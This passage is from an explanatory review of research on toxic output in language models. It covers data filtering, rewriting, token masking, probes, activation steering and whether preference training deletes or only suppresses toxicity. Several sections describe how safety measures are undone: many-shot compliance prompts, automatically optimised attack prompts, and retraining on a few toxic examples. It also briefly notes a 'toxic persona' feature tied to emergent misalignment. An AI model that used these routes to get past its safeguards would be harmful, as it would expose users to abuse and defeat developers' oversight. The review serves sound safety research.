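| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8 | 71.3 | −23.8 | −1.6 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0 | 65.2 | −35.0 | −1.8 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8 | 55.0 | −52.1 | −5.2 |
| Pages with a listed word | 78.6% | 31.8 | 74.7 | −25.6 | −1.8 |
| Least toxic text | 92.2% | 49.6 | 87.8 | +15.6 | +1.4 |
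| Low quality, lenient threshold | 90.6% | 46.0 | 85.4 | +7.3 | −0.1 |
| Low quality, middle threshold | 73.3% | 44.8 | 85.2 | +11.1 | +1.2 |
| Low quality, strict threshold | 45.6% | 44.7 | 86.5 | +9.6 | +1.8 |
| Highest-quality text | 73.3% | 44.3 | 86.3 | +9.7 | −0.9 |

Toxicity filtering halved toxic output at the strictest threshold but also made the models worse at recognising toxicity. Recognition scores fell by 5.2% on average, and by more on difficult cases. On one set of examples that people had written to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on an easier set it fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. Presumably a model needs examples of toxic text to learn its less obvious forms. Having less training data does not explain the decline, because the strictest quality filter removed even more text and recognition improved.

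The filters also affected the model's scores on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity. The strictest toxicity filter lowered scores by 2.7% on average, while all the quality filters raised them, by 0.7% to 2.5%. A developer who judged filters only by these tests would choose a quality filter and get a slightly more toxic model.

Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in their data had higher quality scores than less toxic ones, which helps explain why training on better-written text can make a model more toxic. Books are the clearest case because they are well edited but contain more profanity and sex than the other sources. Leaving books out of the Pile cut toxic output by 6.2%, while leaving out Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. A quality filter that mostly deletes badly written but non-toxic pages therefore raises the share of toxic text in the remaining data, much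 as Stranisci and Hardmeier found when they audited such filters.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic output. The team concedes that a single quality score does not explain this. The increases are also small, and the team trained each variant only once, so chance may have contributed. The effect of toxicity filtering is much better established because it is larger and grows steadily as the filter gets stricter.

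The effect of a threshold depends on the collection. Removing text that scored above 0.3 left about 60% of both C4 and the Pile, but it cut toxic output by 52% with C4 and by only 31% with the Pile. Thresholds also aren't comparable between studies. Welbl's threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of C4's documents, while Longpre's more lenient 0.3 kept 61% of the data. One possible reason is that Welbl's copy of C4 had already been filtered with the word list. Perspective may also have changed between the studies.

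Longpre's team recommended that developers prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining and reduce toxic output later by other means. Research on training data has since moved towards changing text instead of deleting it, and towards filtering out dangerous knowledge.

### Rewriting toxic text

Deleting a rude comment about a library closure also deletes the news of the closure. A developer could instead rewrite "Those idiots on the council shut the library again" as "The council has shut the library again, which was a bad decision". Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, automated this with two language models. They instructed the first to rewrite toxic text politely. The second, a small model trained on hate speech, indicates what the first should avoid.

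At each token, the software measures the difference δ between the two models' next-token probabilities and computes

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)),

which is 0 when the models agree and approaches 1 as they diverge. It then finds the tokens that the hate-speech model favours most strongly compared with the rewriting model, and lowers the rewriting model's scores for them. A larger α means that it lowers more tokens' scores, and by more. The software produces several rewrites and keeps the one with the best average of two measures: low toxicity according to the classifier Detoxify, and similarity in meaning to the original.

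The team then trained existing models further on the rewritten text. For GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, toxicity probability fell from 54% to 18% on prompts about groups that the rewritten text covered, and from 40% to 19% on prompts about disabled people, whom it did not cover. (The 42% starting value in the paper's abstract is the result of rival methods, not of the untreated model.) For Meta's LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 59% to 16% on the covered groups. When the rewrites were made with instructions alone, without the hate-speech model, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability was still 48%.

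These figures probably overstate the improvement. Detoxify helped to choose the rewrites and also scored the final output. The trained models also repeated themselves more: for GPT2-XL, a measure of the variety of three-word sequences across the 25 completions fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Similar completions offer fewer chances of failure than varied ones, so some of the improvement may come from repetition. The output also became less natural by another model's estimate, especially for LLaMA2.

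More importantly, all these models had already been pretrained on ordinary web text. The experiment shows that further training on rewritten hate speech can suppress toxic output, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewrote the toxic part of a pretraining set and trained a new model on it. Unlike deletion, rewriting may also preserve a prejudiced claim in polite language if the rewrite stays close to the original meaning.

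### Filtering single tokens

A filter can also act on something smaller than a sentence. *Dolma*'s developers filtered sentence by sentence, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) takes the idea down to individual tokens, with the aim of controlling what a model is able to do. One simple way to filter tokens is to change the quantity that training reduces. Instead of the sum of −log P(x_t | x_<t) over all tokens, a developer can use

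Σ m_t · (−log P(x_t | x_<t)),

where m_t is 0 for each unwanted token and 1 for every other. The model still receives the unwanted tokens as context, but training no longer rewards predicting them. In "A fan called the referee a worthless idiot, and the club has apologised", the developer could set m_t to 0 for "worthless idiot" alone. The model would still learn that clubs apologise after such remarks.

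Token filtering works better on toxic language when the toxicity is in particular tokens, as it is with slurs. In "How brave of her to apply for a job that involves thinking", the insult is spread across the sentence, so a developer would have to mask most of it. Token filtering also needs a classifier that can reliably label single words in context, which is harder than scoring a page.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge

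In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford removed text containing knowledge useful for biological weapons, rather than rude language. They wanted models that would lack this knowledge even after someone downloaded and retrained them. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, about five times as many as Welbl's models had, on 550 billion tokens each.

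The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The strict version removed every flagged document. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final training stage and kept those it classified as harmless. The whole procedure took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

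The team tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full test. Guessing among four options gives 25%. The unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the model with the milder filter 33.9%, so filtering removed about half of the advantage over guessing. On a harder version, in which the model could not compare the options, filtered models did no better than chance. General ability hardly changed. The scores on a broad knowledge test were 45.7% and 44.7%, and the filtered model did slightly better on three other tests.

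Safety measures applied after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining on harmful material. O'Brien's filtered models still resisted relearning the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore that knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

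The paper notes that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training in absolute terms. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. Getting good training material may be the bigger obstacle. The biology texts and questions are part of a larger set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. The filter also gave no protection when the prompt included a research abstract with the answer, which filtered models used about as well as the unfiltered one.

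O'Brien and colleagues write that filtering "appears insufficient to suppress harmful propensities such as producing toxic text". By propensities they mean ways of behaving that require no precise knowledge. They base this partly on Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text sometimes resisted hostile prompts less well than unfiltered models. They also base it on their own attacks on two of Maini's models, one filtered and one unfiltered, both with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it was much easier to make it comply by filling the prompt with examples of compliance.

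### Why a fact is easier to remove than an insult

The reasoning behind this contrast is that a model has to learn a fact from somewhere but can assemble an insult from ordinary words. For example, it can't work out from grammar or common sense which mutations allow a virus to spread between mammals. If it has never been trained on the relevant papers, it has to guess, and there may be only one right answer. But it can produce "You have the charm of a wet sock" after learning about charm from novels and wet socks from hiking blogs, and thousands of other combinations would insult the listener just as well.

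In Welbl's experiment, the model trained on the most strictly filtered data could still predict much of the language in toxic documents. Its loss on highly toxic documents was 3.52, while guessing blindly among its 32,000 tokens would give a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. Most of the words and nearly all of the grammar in such documents also occur in civil text, so the model had already learned them and could use them to continue a hostile prompt in the same manner. For 41% of toxic prompts, Perspective rated at least one of its completions toxic.

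A prompt can also supply facts, as the test with research abstracts showed. In practice, though, people often write angrily, use insults or quote them in a conversation, while few include a virology paper that contains the answer they need.

This argument needs caution, partly because O'Brien's test of Maini's models is only indirect evidence about insults. The models were small, and the test measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxic wording. Some of the apparent advantage of filtering knowledge may also reflect a better filter, since a word list can find specialised biology by its distinctive vocabulary, but much hostility has none. That is less likely to be the full explanation because Welbl's strictest threshold removed 78% of the documents and the model still produced completions flagged as toxic, although some of those were false alarms.

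Knowledge tests measure how often a model answers correctly, while toxicity tests measure whether it produces toxic text at least once in 25 attempts. A model guessing at random among four options would answer correctly at least once in 25 attempts 99.9% of the time, so by the toxicity standard, no filter would count as removing any knowledge. The different standards are reasonable because the harms differ. One correct answer among many wrong ones is of little use to someone who cannot tell which it is, but one insult among 24 polite replies still has its full effect on the person who reads it.

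Filtering should remove some kinds of toxic language more easily than others. Slurs and the code words that members of hate groups use to recognise one another are specific words, which a model has to learn from text in which people use or discuss them. Filtering should therefore work on them much as it works on facts. Sneering, condescension and threats in plain words are harder to remove. Consistent with this, filtering with Longpre's word list cut toxic output by only a quarter.

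However, a model can work out some facts from others. The model with the milder filter still scored nine points above chance on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps because general biology narrows down the answers. A larger model that knows more about neighbouring subjects might fill more of the gaps. O'Brien's team tested only one size of model, and none as capable as current commercial systems, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of filtering knowledge would remain in larger or more capable models.

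## How learned associations produce toxic text

Even models trained on the most strictly filtered data in these experiments could continue a hostile prompt with more hostile text. To predict the next token well, a model has to distinguish kinds of text, because the same words continue differently in each. "You are such a" usually leads to a compliment in a thank-you letter and to an insult in an online quarrel. Ordinary training data does not label these kinds, so the model learns to estimate the kind from the preceding words. A small amount of toxic text can teach it roughly how hostile writing continues, and a hostile prompt then makes that kind of continuation probable.

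### A sum over kinds of text

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, a proposal for giving language models a separate control channel, write this as a formula:

P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_k P(x_t | x_<t, k) · P(k | x_<t)

Here k indexes the kinds of text in the training data. The first factor is the probability of the next token if the text is of kind k. The second is the probability that the text is of kind k, given everything before the token. In their example, the two kinds are Wikipedia and Reddit, and a few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt can shift the prediction towards what Reddit users write.

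Bayes' rule gives the second factor. For two kinds, hostile (H) and civil (C), it is simplest in terms of odds:

P(H | x_<t) / P(C | x_<t) = P(H) / P(C) × P(x_<t | H) / P(x_<t | C)

Gehman and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of online content is abusive or toxic. Suppose that 0.1% of the training text is hostile, the low end of that range, and that each hostile phrase in a prompt is 200 times as likely to appear in hostile text as in civil text. The odds that the prompt comes from hostile text start at 1 to 999. One hostile phrase raises them to 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%. A second phrase multiplies the odds by 200 again, to about 40 to 1, or 98%.

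Now suppose a filter removes 95% of the hostile text, which cuts the prior twentyfold, to 0.005%. The last two columns of the table show the probability that the next word is a particular insult, assuming that insult has a 10% chance of coming next in hostile text and a 0.01% chance in civil text.

| Hostile phrases in the prompt | Text is hostile, unfiltered | Text is hostile, filtered | Insult comes next, unfiltered | Insult comes next, filtered |
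| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 17% | 1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 98% | 67% | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 10% | 10% |

Filtering makes the insult about 15 times less likely after one hostile phrase, but only a third less likely after two, and it makes almost no difference after three. This is because each phrase adds ln 200, or 5.3, to the log-odds, while the filter subtracts a fixed ln 20, or 3.0. A hostile user can therefore offset the filter with little more than half a phrase. Even a filter that left only a millionth of the hostile text would subtract 13.8, which is less than three phrases add.

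Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write a model's distribution as αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is an ill-behaved component with prior weight α and P₊ is a well-behaved one. They assume the two are distinguishable, meaning that each sentence drawn from P₋ adds at least β on average to the log-odds of P₋ over P₊. Under this assumption, for any α above zero, some prompt makes the model behave like P₋. The prompt must be roughly ln(1/α)/β sentences long, so its length grows very slowly as α shrinks.

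Since each phrase adds about the same amount to the log-odds, the probability of the hostile kind should follow an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports such curves as the number of examples in a prompt grows. This may be why a model can stay polite through one provocation and abruptly turn hostile after the next.

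### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is a simplification, and the figure of 200 is invented. The number might be higher for a slur and much lower for "idiot", since friends use it in jokes. Hostile phrases are also not independent of one another. Once a character in a novel has insulted someone, a second insult is more likely, so it is weaker evidence about the kind of text than the first was.

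Besides changing the prior, filtering leaves a model less hostile text from which to learn the first factor, how hostile text continues. With a twentieth of the examples, the model will learn this less well. Welbl's most strictly filtered model did become much worse at predicting toxic documents.

Experiments fit the formula only loosely. The formula implies that filtering should help much less once a prompt is strongly hostile. Yet Welbl's strictest filter cut the estimated share of toxic completions to about a quarter of its original level both without a prompt (from 0.7% to 0.16%) and with toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues got results closer to the prediction when they trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents. By the same calculation, which treats all prompts in a group as equally risky, the share of toxic completions fell to about a quarter of its original level without a prompt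 (from 1.6% to 0.4%), but only to about 43% of it with toxic prompts (from 8.1% to 3.5%).

The fit is probably loose because most toxic prompts in the dataset are weaker evidence of hostile text than two phrases that each raise its odds 200-fold. These prompts are short, and often a single rude word makes them toxic. As long as the probability of hostile text stays low, it falls almost in proportion to the prior, so filtering keeps most of its effect. The formula predicts that filtering loses much of its effect on longer and more hostile prompts.

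The formula's most serious problem arises when the training data contain no hostile text. Then P(H) is zero, and no prompt can raise it, because any multiple of zero is zero. The formula therefore implies that a perfectly filtered model would never write hostile text. Wolf's theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires α to be above zero. But a neural network can do more than choose among the kinds of text in its training data. It can also copy a prompt and combine familiar words in new ways, so it could still write hostile text.

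### Imitation and recombination

Language models learn to reuse words and patterns from earlier in a text because even civil text is full of repetition, such as a surname that recurs in an article or the chorus of a song. If a prompt contains six forum posts that all end with the same slur, repeating the slur is a good prediction for the seventh, even if the slur was rare in training. The same ability applies to tone, so after three rude answers to three questions, a fourth rude answer is also a good prediction. Developers can't filter this ability out, because the model also needs it to keep a character's name the same throughout a story.

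A model can recombine ordinary words into an insult, such as "the charm of a wet sock", even when the prompt contains no hostile words. Civil text also contains plenty of information about what hurts people. Advice columns explain which remarks ruin friendships, and obituaries show what people like others to say about them, which a model can easily reverse to produce an insult.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested whether models trained on data with medical tokens removed could learn to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained this way refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. A model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

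Rathi and Radford, who ran the experiment, suggest that the token-filtered model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They add that this would not work for toxicity, because the words in toxic text also appear in other contexts in the training data. "Charm" and "sock" are familiar words, so a model could not detect the insult by looking for unfamiliar ones. This helps reconcile their result with the Longpre team's finding that toxicity filters made models worse at recognising toxic text.

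### Quoted insults

Filters that score whole documents usually keep news reports, court records and novels that quote insults. A model trained on them learns how angry people talk and how writers introduce angry talk, for example with "he shouted" and an opening quotation mark. In the formula, a civil article with a hostile quotation is a separate kind of text, and its prior stays well above zero even after a filter has removed every openly abusive page.

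Gehman and colleagues found signs of such associations in the prompts that gave all their models trouble. For 1,225 prompts, each of the five untreated models wrote at least one completion with a toxicity score of 0.9. For 327 of these prompts, every model the team had treated to reduce toxicity also wrote one. Many of the prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set expression, such as "full of", which people often finish with a swear word. The team identified these patterns by reading the prompts and did not test the effect of removing the quotation mark.

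Models can learn from fragments as short as a quotation. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that users could get basic French out of GPT-2 even though its developers trained it on English documents with only occasional bits of French, such as a quoted sentence. Learning how people insult each other takes far fewer examples than learning a language. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that deleting every hostile document would still leave enough hostile speech for a model to learn from.

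### Names of groups

A minority group's name can also raise the probability of hostile text. If people often mention the group to attack it, the name becomes evidence that an attack will follow, even in a neutral prompt. Suppose a training set has 10,000 passages that name some group, and 1,000 of them are hostile. A model that has learned these proportions would give a hostile passage a 10% probability after the name alone.

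Filters reduce this association less than their catch rates suggest, because they also delete harmless mentions. A filter that catches 95% of the 1,000 hostile passages leaves 50. The probability would fall to about 0.55% if the filter kept all 9,000 harmless passages, but only to 1.1% if it wrongly removed half of them. These numbers are invented, but classifiers do flag harmless sentences about minorities more often than other harmless sentences, so wrongful deletions can offset part of the filter's benefit for the groups that people insult most.

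### How a model represents toxicity

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Researchers often think of a concept such as toxicity as a direction in the space of these numbers. A linear probe finds the direction v that best separates toxic from non-toxic texts, and a new text's position along v serves as its toxicity score.

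Probes find such a direction easily, but it mixes toxicity with other things, including topic. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), probes detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Predicting from the topic alone gave 71.4%. A probe can therefore do well partly by detecting subjects that people tend to argue about.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) fitted probes at many layers of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and found that the direction also differed considerably from layer to layer, becoming more alike only near the output. In the layer the paper examined most closely, the information was spread over many numbers, so switching off a single "toxic neuron" would probably achieve little.

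Some internal features seem to represent a kind of speaker. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it artificially made the model better at predicting every dataset of incorrect advice tested, and worse at predicting almost every dataset of correct advice. The feature is thus connected with bad advice as well as rude words, much as a reader might expect a spiteful character in a novel to lie. Post-training can suppress such features without removing them.

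### Training on more toxic text

If a model represents toxicity clearly, developers might be able to use that representation to prevent toxic output. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding toxic text to the training data makes the representation clearer and the output easier to control.

They began with a toy model. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. The team defined the entanglement of a feature i as

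E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. It matters because changing one feature also changes those that overlap with it. If two directions have an overlap of 0.8, moving the activations by 10 units along one moves them by 8 units along the other.

The toy model's training data came from three simple generators, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own way. The model had to represent the resulting 12 sequences in only four dimensions. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. The team varied one generator's share of the data and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When that generator was rare, its sequences were more entangled than the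 others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained language models with the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of C4, the filtered web collection, for every model and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25% of the data. The training data totaled 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each mixture.

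Adding 4chan text did not reduce the models' general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20%. Guessing gives 25%, so a decline would be hard to detect in models this small. The models also became steadily better at identifying toxic text, consistent with what Longpre's team found.

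To examine the representations, the team fitted a probe to each of the 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about 13 groups with human toxicity ratings. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model with 4chan text also had more heads with especially accurate probes, which matters more for control.

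The team also listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained without 4chan text and 11 for the model trained with it. Group names also appear, with "Gay" in the first list and "Jew" in the second. This fits the idea that models link such names with hostility. But the team found these directions using Jigsaw's labelled comments, and those that contain identity words are often labelled toxic, so the link may come from the labels instead of from pretraining.

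### Steering the more toxic model

Li's team then tried to make the models less toxic with inference-time intervention, a form of activation steering. During generation, software changes the activations h of the 30 most accurate heads. In simplified form, it replaces h with

h − s·v,

where v is the toxic direction for that head and s is the strength. The team used three strengths and compared steering with more common methods. One was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful. Another was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on good replies. The third was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse replies.

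The table gives Perspective toxicity scores from 0 to 100, measured on 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). The loss is measured on ordinary web text, and lower is better.

| Treatment | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RTP | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
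| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the C4 model when neither was treated, but less toxic when both received any of the same treatments. With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. It increased at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

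The team also compared two forms of tagging, which add a toxicity score or a short description to each training sentence. These models scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, worse than the 4chan model with weak steering, and 28.3 and 30.1 on RTP, hardly better than the untreated C4 model. Their losses, 2.71 and 2.73, were also higher than with weak steering. But if the tagged data contained only C4 text, there were few toxic sentences to label, so the comparison provides little evidence about tagging a more toxic collection.

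Li and colleagues claim that weak steering of the 4chan model beat all the other methods. That holds on ToxiGen, but on RTP the C4 model with strong steering scored lower, 13.3 against 20.1. Comparing treatments at a similar loss is fairer. On RTP, the 4chan model with medium steering (14.3, at a loss of 2.85) did about as well as the C4 model with strong steering (13.3, at 2.88). The benefit of toxic data was large on ToxiGen but disappeared on RTP at this level of steering. Strong steering of the 4chan model gave the lowest scores, but it raised the loss so much that the correct next token became about 46% less probable on average.

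The DPO result may matter more in practice because few deployed assistants use activation steering, while preference training is routine. After DPO, the model trained with 4chan text scored 13.0 on RTP and the C4 model scored 29.7, with almost the same loss. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model's advantage was only about two points.

The mixture formula suggests one possible explanation. *Belief Dynamics* treats steering as a change in the prior probability of a concept. If a model clearly separates hostile from civil text, a developer can lower the weight of hostile text without changing much else. This would also explain why an instruction to be respectful cut the 4chan model's RTP score by almost half but left the C4 model's score unchanged. However, the experiment did not directly measure entanglement in the language models, and a gain of one percentage point in probe accuracy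 is weak evidence for such a large difference.

The team also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompts, using 200 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the C4 model and 82% against the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. With only 200 requests, the 7.5-point gap between the steered models could be due to chance.

### How far the result extends

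Li's team tested only one size of model, trained on about a thousandth of the text used to train a current commercial model. A larger model might form a clear representation of toxicity from the abuse that filters miss, in which case adding more toxic text would achieve little. 4chan also has its own slang and format, which may make it easy for a model to separate from other text for reasons other than its toxicity. Quiet condescension in office emails could be harder to isolate. The team chose the 10% share because it gave the best results on ToxiGen, one of the two tests in the comparison, so the ToxiGen result is probably somewhat inflated.

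Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a larger model or a different source of toxic text. Newer research on steering shows that ordinary models already have usable toxicity directions. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) tested its method on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, among others, and reports up to 43% less toxicity than with an earlier steering method, without a loss of general language ability. *GAPS* (2026) found that stronger steering lowered the MMLU score of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, though adjusting only selected dimensions reduced the loss. Neither paper varied the share of toxic text in the pretraining data, so they can't show whether a larger share would have helped.

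*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) provides the closest supporting evidence. The study gave copies of a partly trained billion-parameter model different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy received ordinary web pages, and another received harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After identical instruction training, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on general preference data then reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and by 24.0 in the other.

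Text about values and rules, without the unsafe drafts, gave little or no such protection. Harmful examples may therefore be useful, but the critiques may have made the difference instead. The benefit also depended on the harmful material coming last, and it nearly vanished when this material was a very small part of the training. Lu's team measured refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models' language became less toxic.

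By contrast, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models behaved worse when synthetic text about misbehaving AI systems was added to their training data, and better when the added text was about well-behaved ones. The experiment wasn't about toxic language, but it shows that adding bad examples can do lasting harm if nothing in the training separates them from good ones.

A developer who followed Li's approach would also depend more on the later treatment. On RTP, the untreated model with 10% 4chan text scored 46.1, while the C4 model scored 31.2. If the developer released the weights, anyone could run the more toxic version by leaving out the steering.

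## What brings out toxic text in a deployed model

Activation steering works only when someone applies it. Post-training is harder to leave out because it changes the model's weights, and most deployed assistants depend on it. But an assistant's replies also depend on its input, which includes the operator's system prompt, the earlier conversation, and any web pages or documents the software retrieved. A hostile passage in any of this text can make a hostile reply more likely. Operators may also train the model further for their own purposes, which changes the weights again.

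### What preference training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO, the preference training that Li's team also used, changes inside a model. They worked with GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Each of its 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron i has two lists of numbers, a key k_i and a value v_i. If x stands for the current activations, the block adds

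Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

to them, where f is close to zero unless the key matches the activations. The key therefore determines when a neuron becomes active, and the value determines which tokens it then makes more likely. With a linear probe, the team found 128 neurons whose values pointed most strongly in the toxic direction. One of them promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", another "garbage" and "trash".

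The team then trained the model on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one civil (y₊) and one toxic (y₋). DPO reduces

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the civil continuation gains probability relative to the toxic one. Only output probabilities appear in the formula, so training can succeed without deleting anything inside the model.

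After DPO, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. Given "You are such a piece of", the trained model wrote "work" and went on to compliment the reader. The weights had barely changed, though, and the toxic neurons' values remained. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in x, so the toxic neurons' keys matched it less often. To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. The score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, while the model's predictions of ordinary text got no worse. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

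*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) disputes part of this account. Lee was also one of its senior researchers. The team set chosen neurons in four untreated models to the average activity those neurons had after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explained the improvement, copying only their activity should have reproduced most of the improvement. The table gives average toxicity scores from the classifier Detoxify on the same 1,199 prompts.

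| Model | Untreated | Copying the 256 most toxic neurons | Copying all neurons that DPO made less toxic | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, a little over half of all neurons pushed the output less towards toxicity and the others pushed it more, for a net reduction. Copying only the neurons that pushed less beat DPO in two models and came close in the other two. This result is less impressive because those neurons were chosen for lowering toxicity.

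The two studies are compatible on the main point. Amplifying seven neurons tenfold can bring toxic text back, but that does not show that DPO worked by quieting them. Both teams found that DPO hardly changed the weights, and neither found that it had deleted anything.

### How easily the toxicity comes back

If post-training only suppresses toxic text, a little further training should restore it. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tested this and proposed a method, REPO, that tries to remove the model's internal distinction between toxic and civil text. REPO attaches a small classifier to the model's last layer. The classifier learns to tell from the activations at each token whether the continuation is toxic or civil, while the model learns to make the two indistinguishable. In simplified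 form, training the model reduces

α · L_keep − (1 − α) · L_tell,

where L_keep measures how far its predictions on civil text have drifted from the original model's, L_tell is the classifier's error, and α balances the two. The minus sign means that the model improves when the classifier does worse.

The team detoxified GPT-2 medium with several methods and then tried to undo it. They trained the models on 10 toxic examples or 1,000 civil ones, and separately used software to search for prompts that would reverse the detoxification. The scores are average Perspective scores on RealToxicityPrompts, where the untreated model scored 0.513.

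| Method | After treatment | After 10 toxic examples | After 1,000 civil examples | With optimised prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 | 0.660 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.314 | 0.393 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 | 0.208 |

Retraining on ten toxic examples undid 46% of DPO's reduction in toxicity and 29% of REPO's, so even a method designed for erasure left some toxic behaviour that could be recovered. After the same retraining, the model treated with circuit breaking was more toxic than the untreated model. The optimised prompts also made the DPO model more toxic than the untreated one, but they hardly affected the REPO model.

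Training on civil examples undid less than 5% of DPO's improvement in GPT-2. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, however, it raised the DPO model's toxicity score as much as training on toxic examples did, from 0.244 to 0.304. These are small base models, and assistants get far more post-training.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reproduces suppression in a toy network in which the researchers know exactly where the information is. Training pushed an output below the threshold at which it becomes visible, but a usable signal remained, and restoring a single number partly exposed it. We don't yet know whether language models suppress toxic text in the same way.

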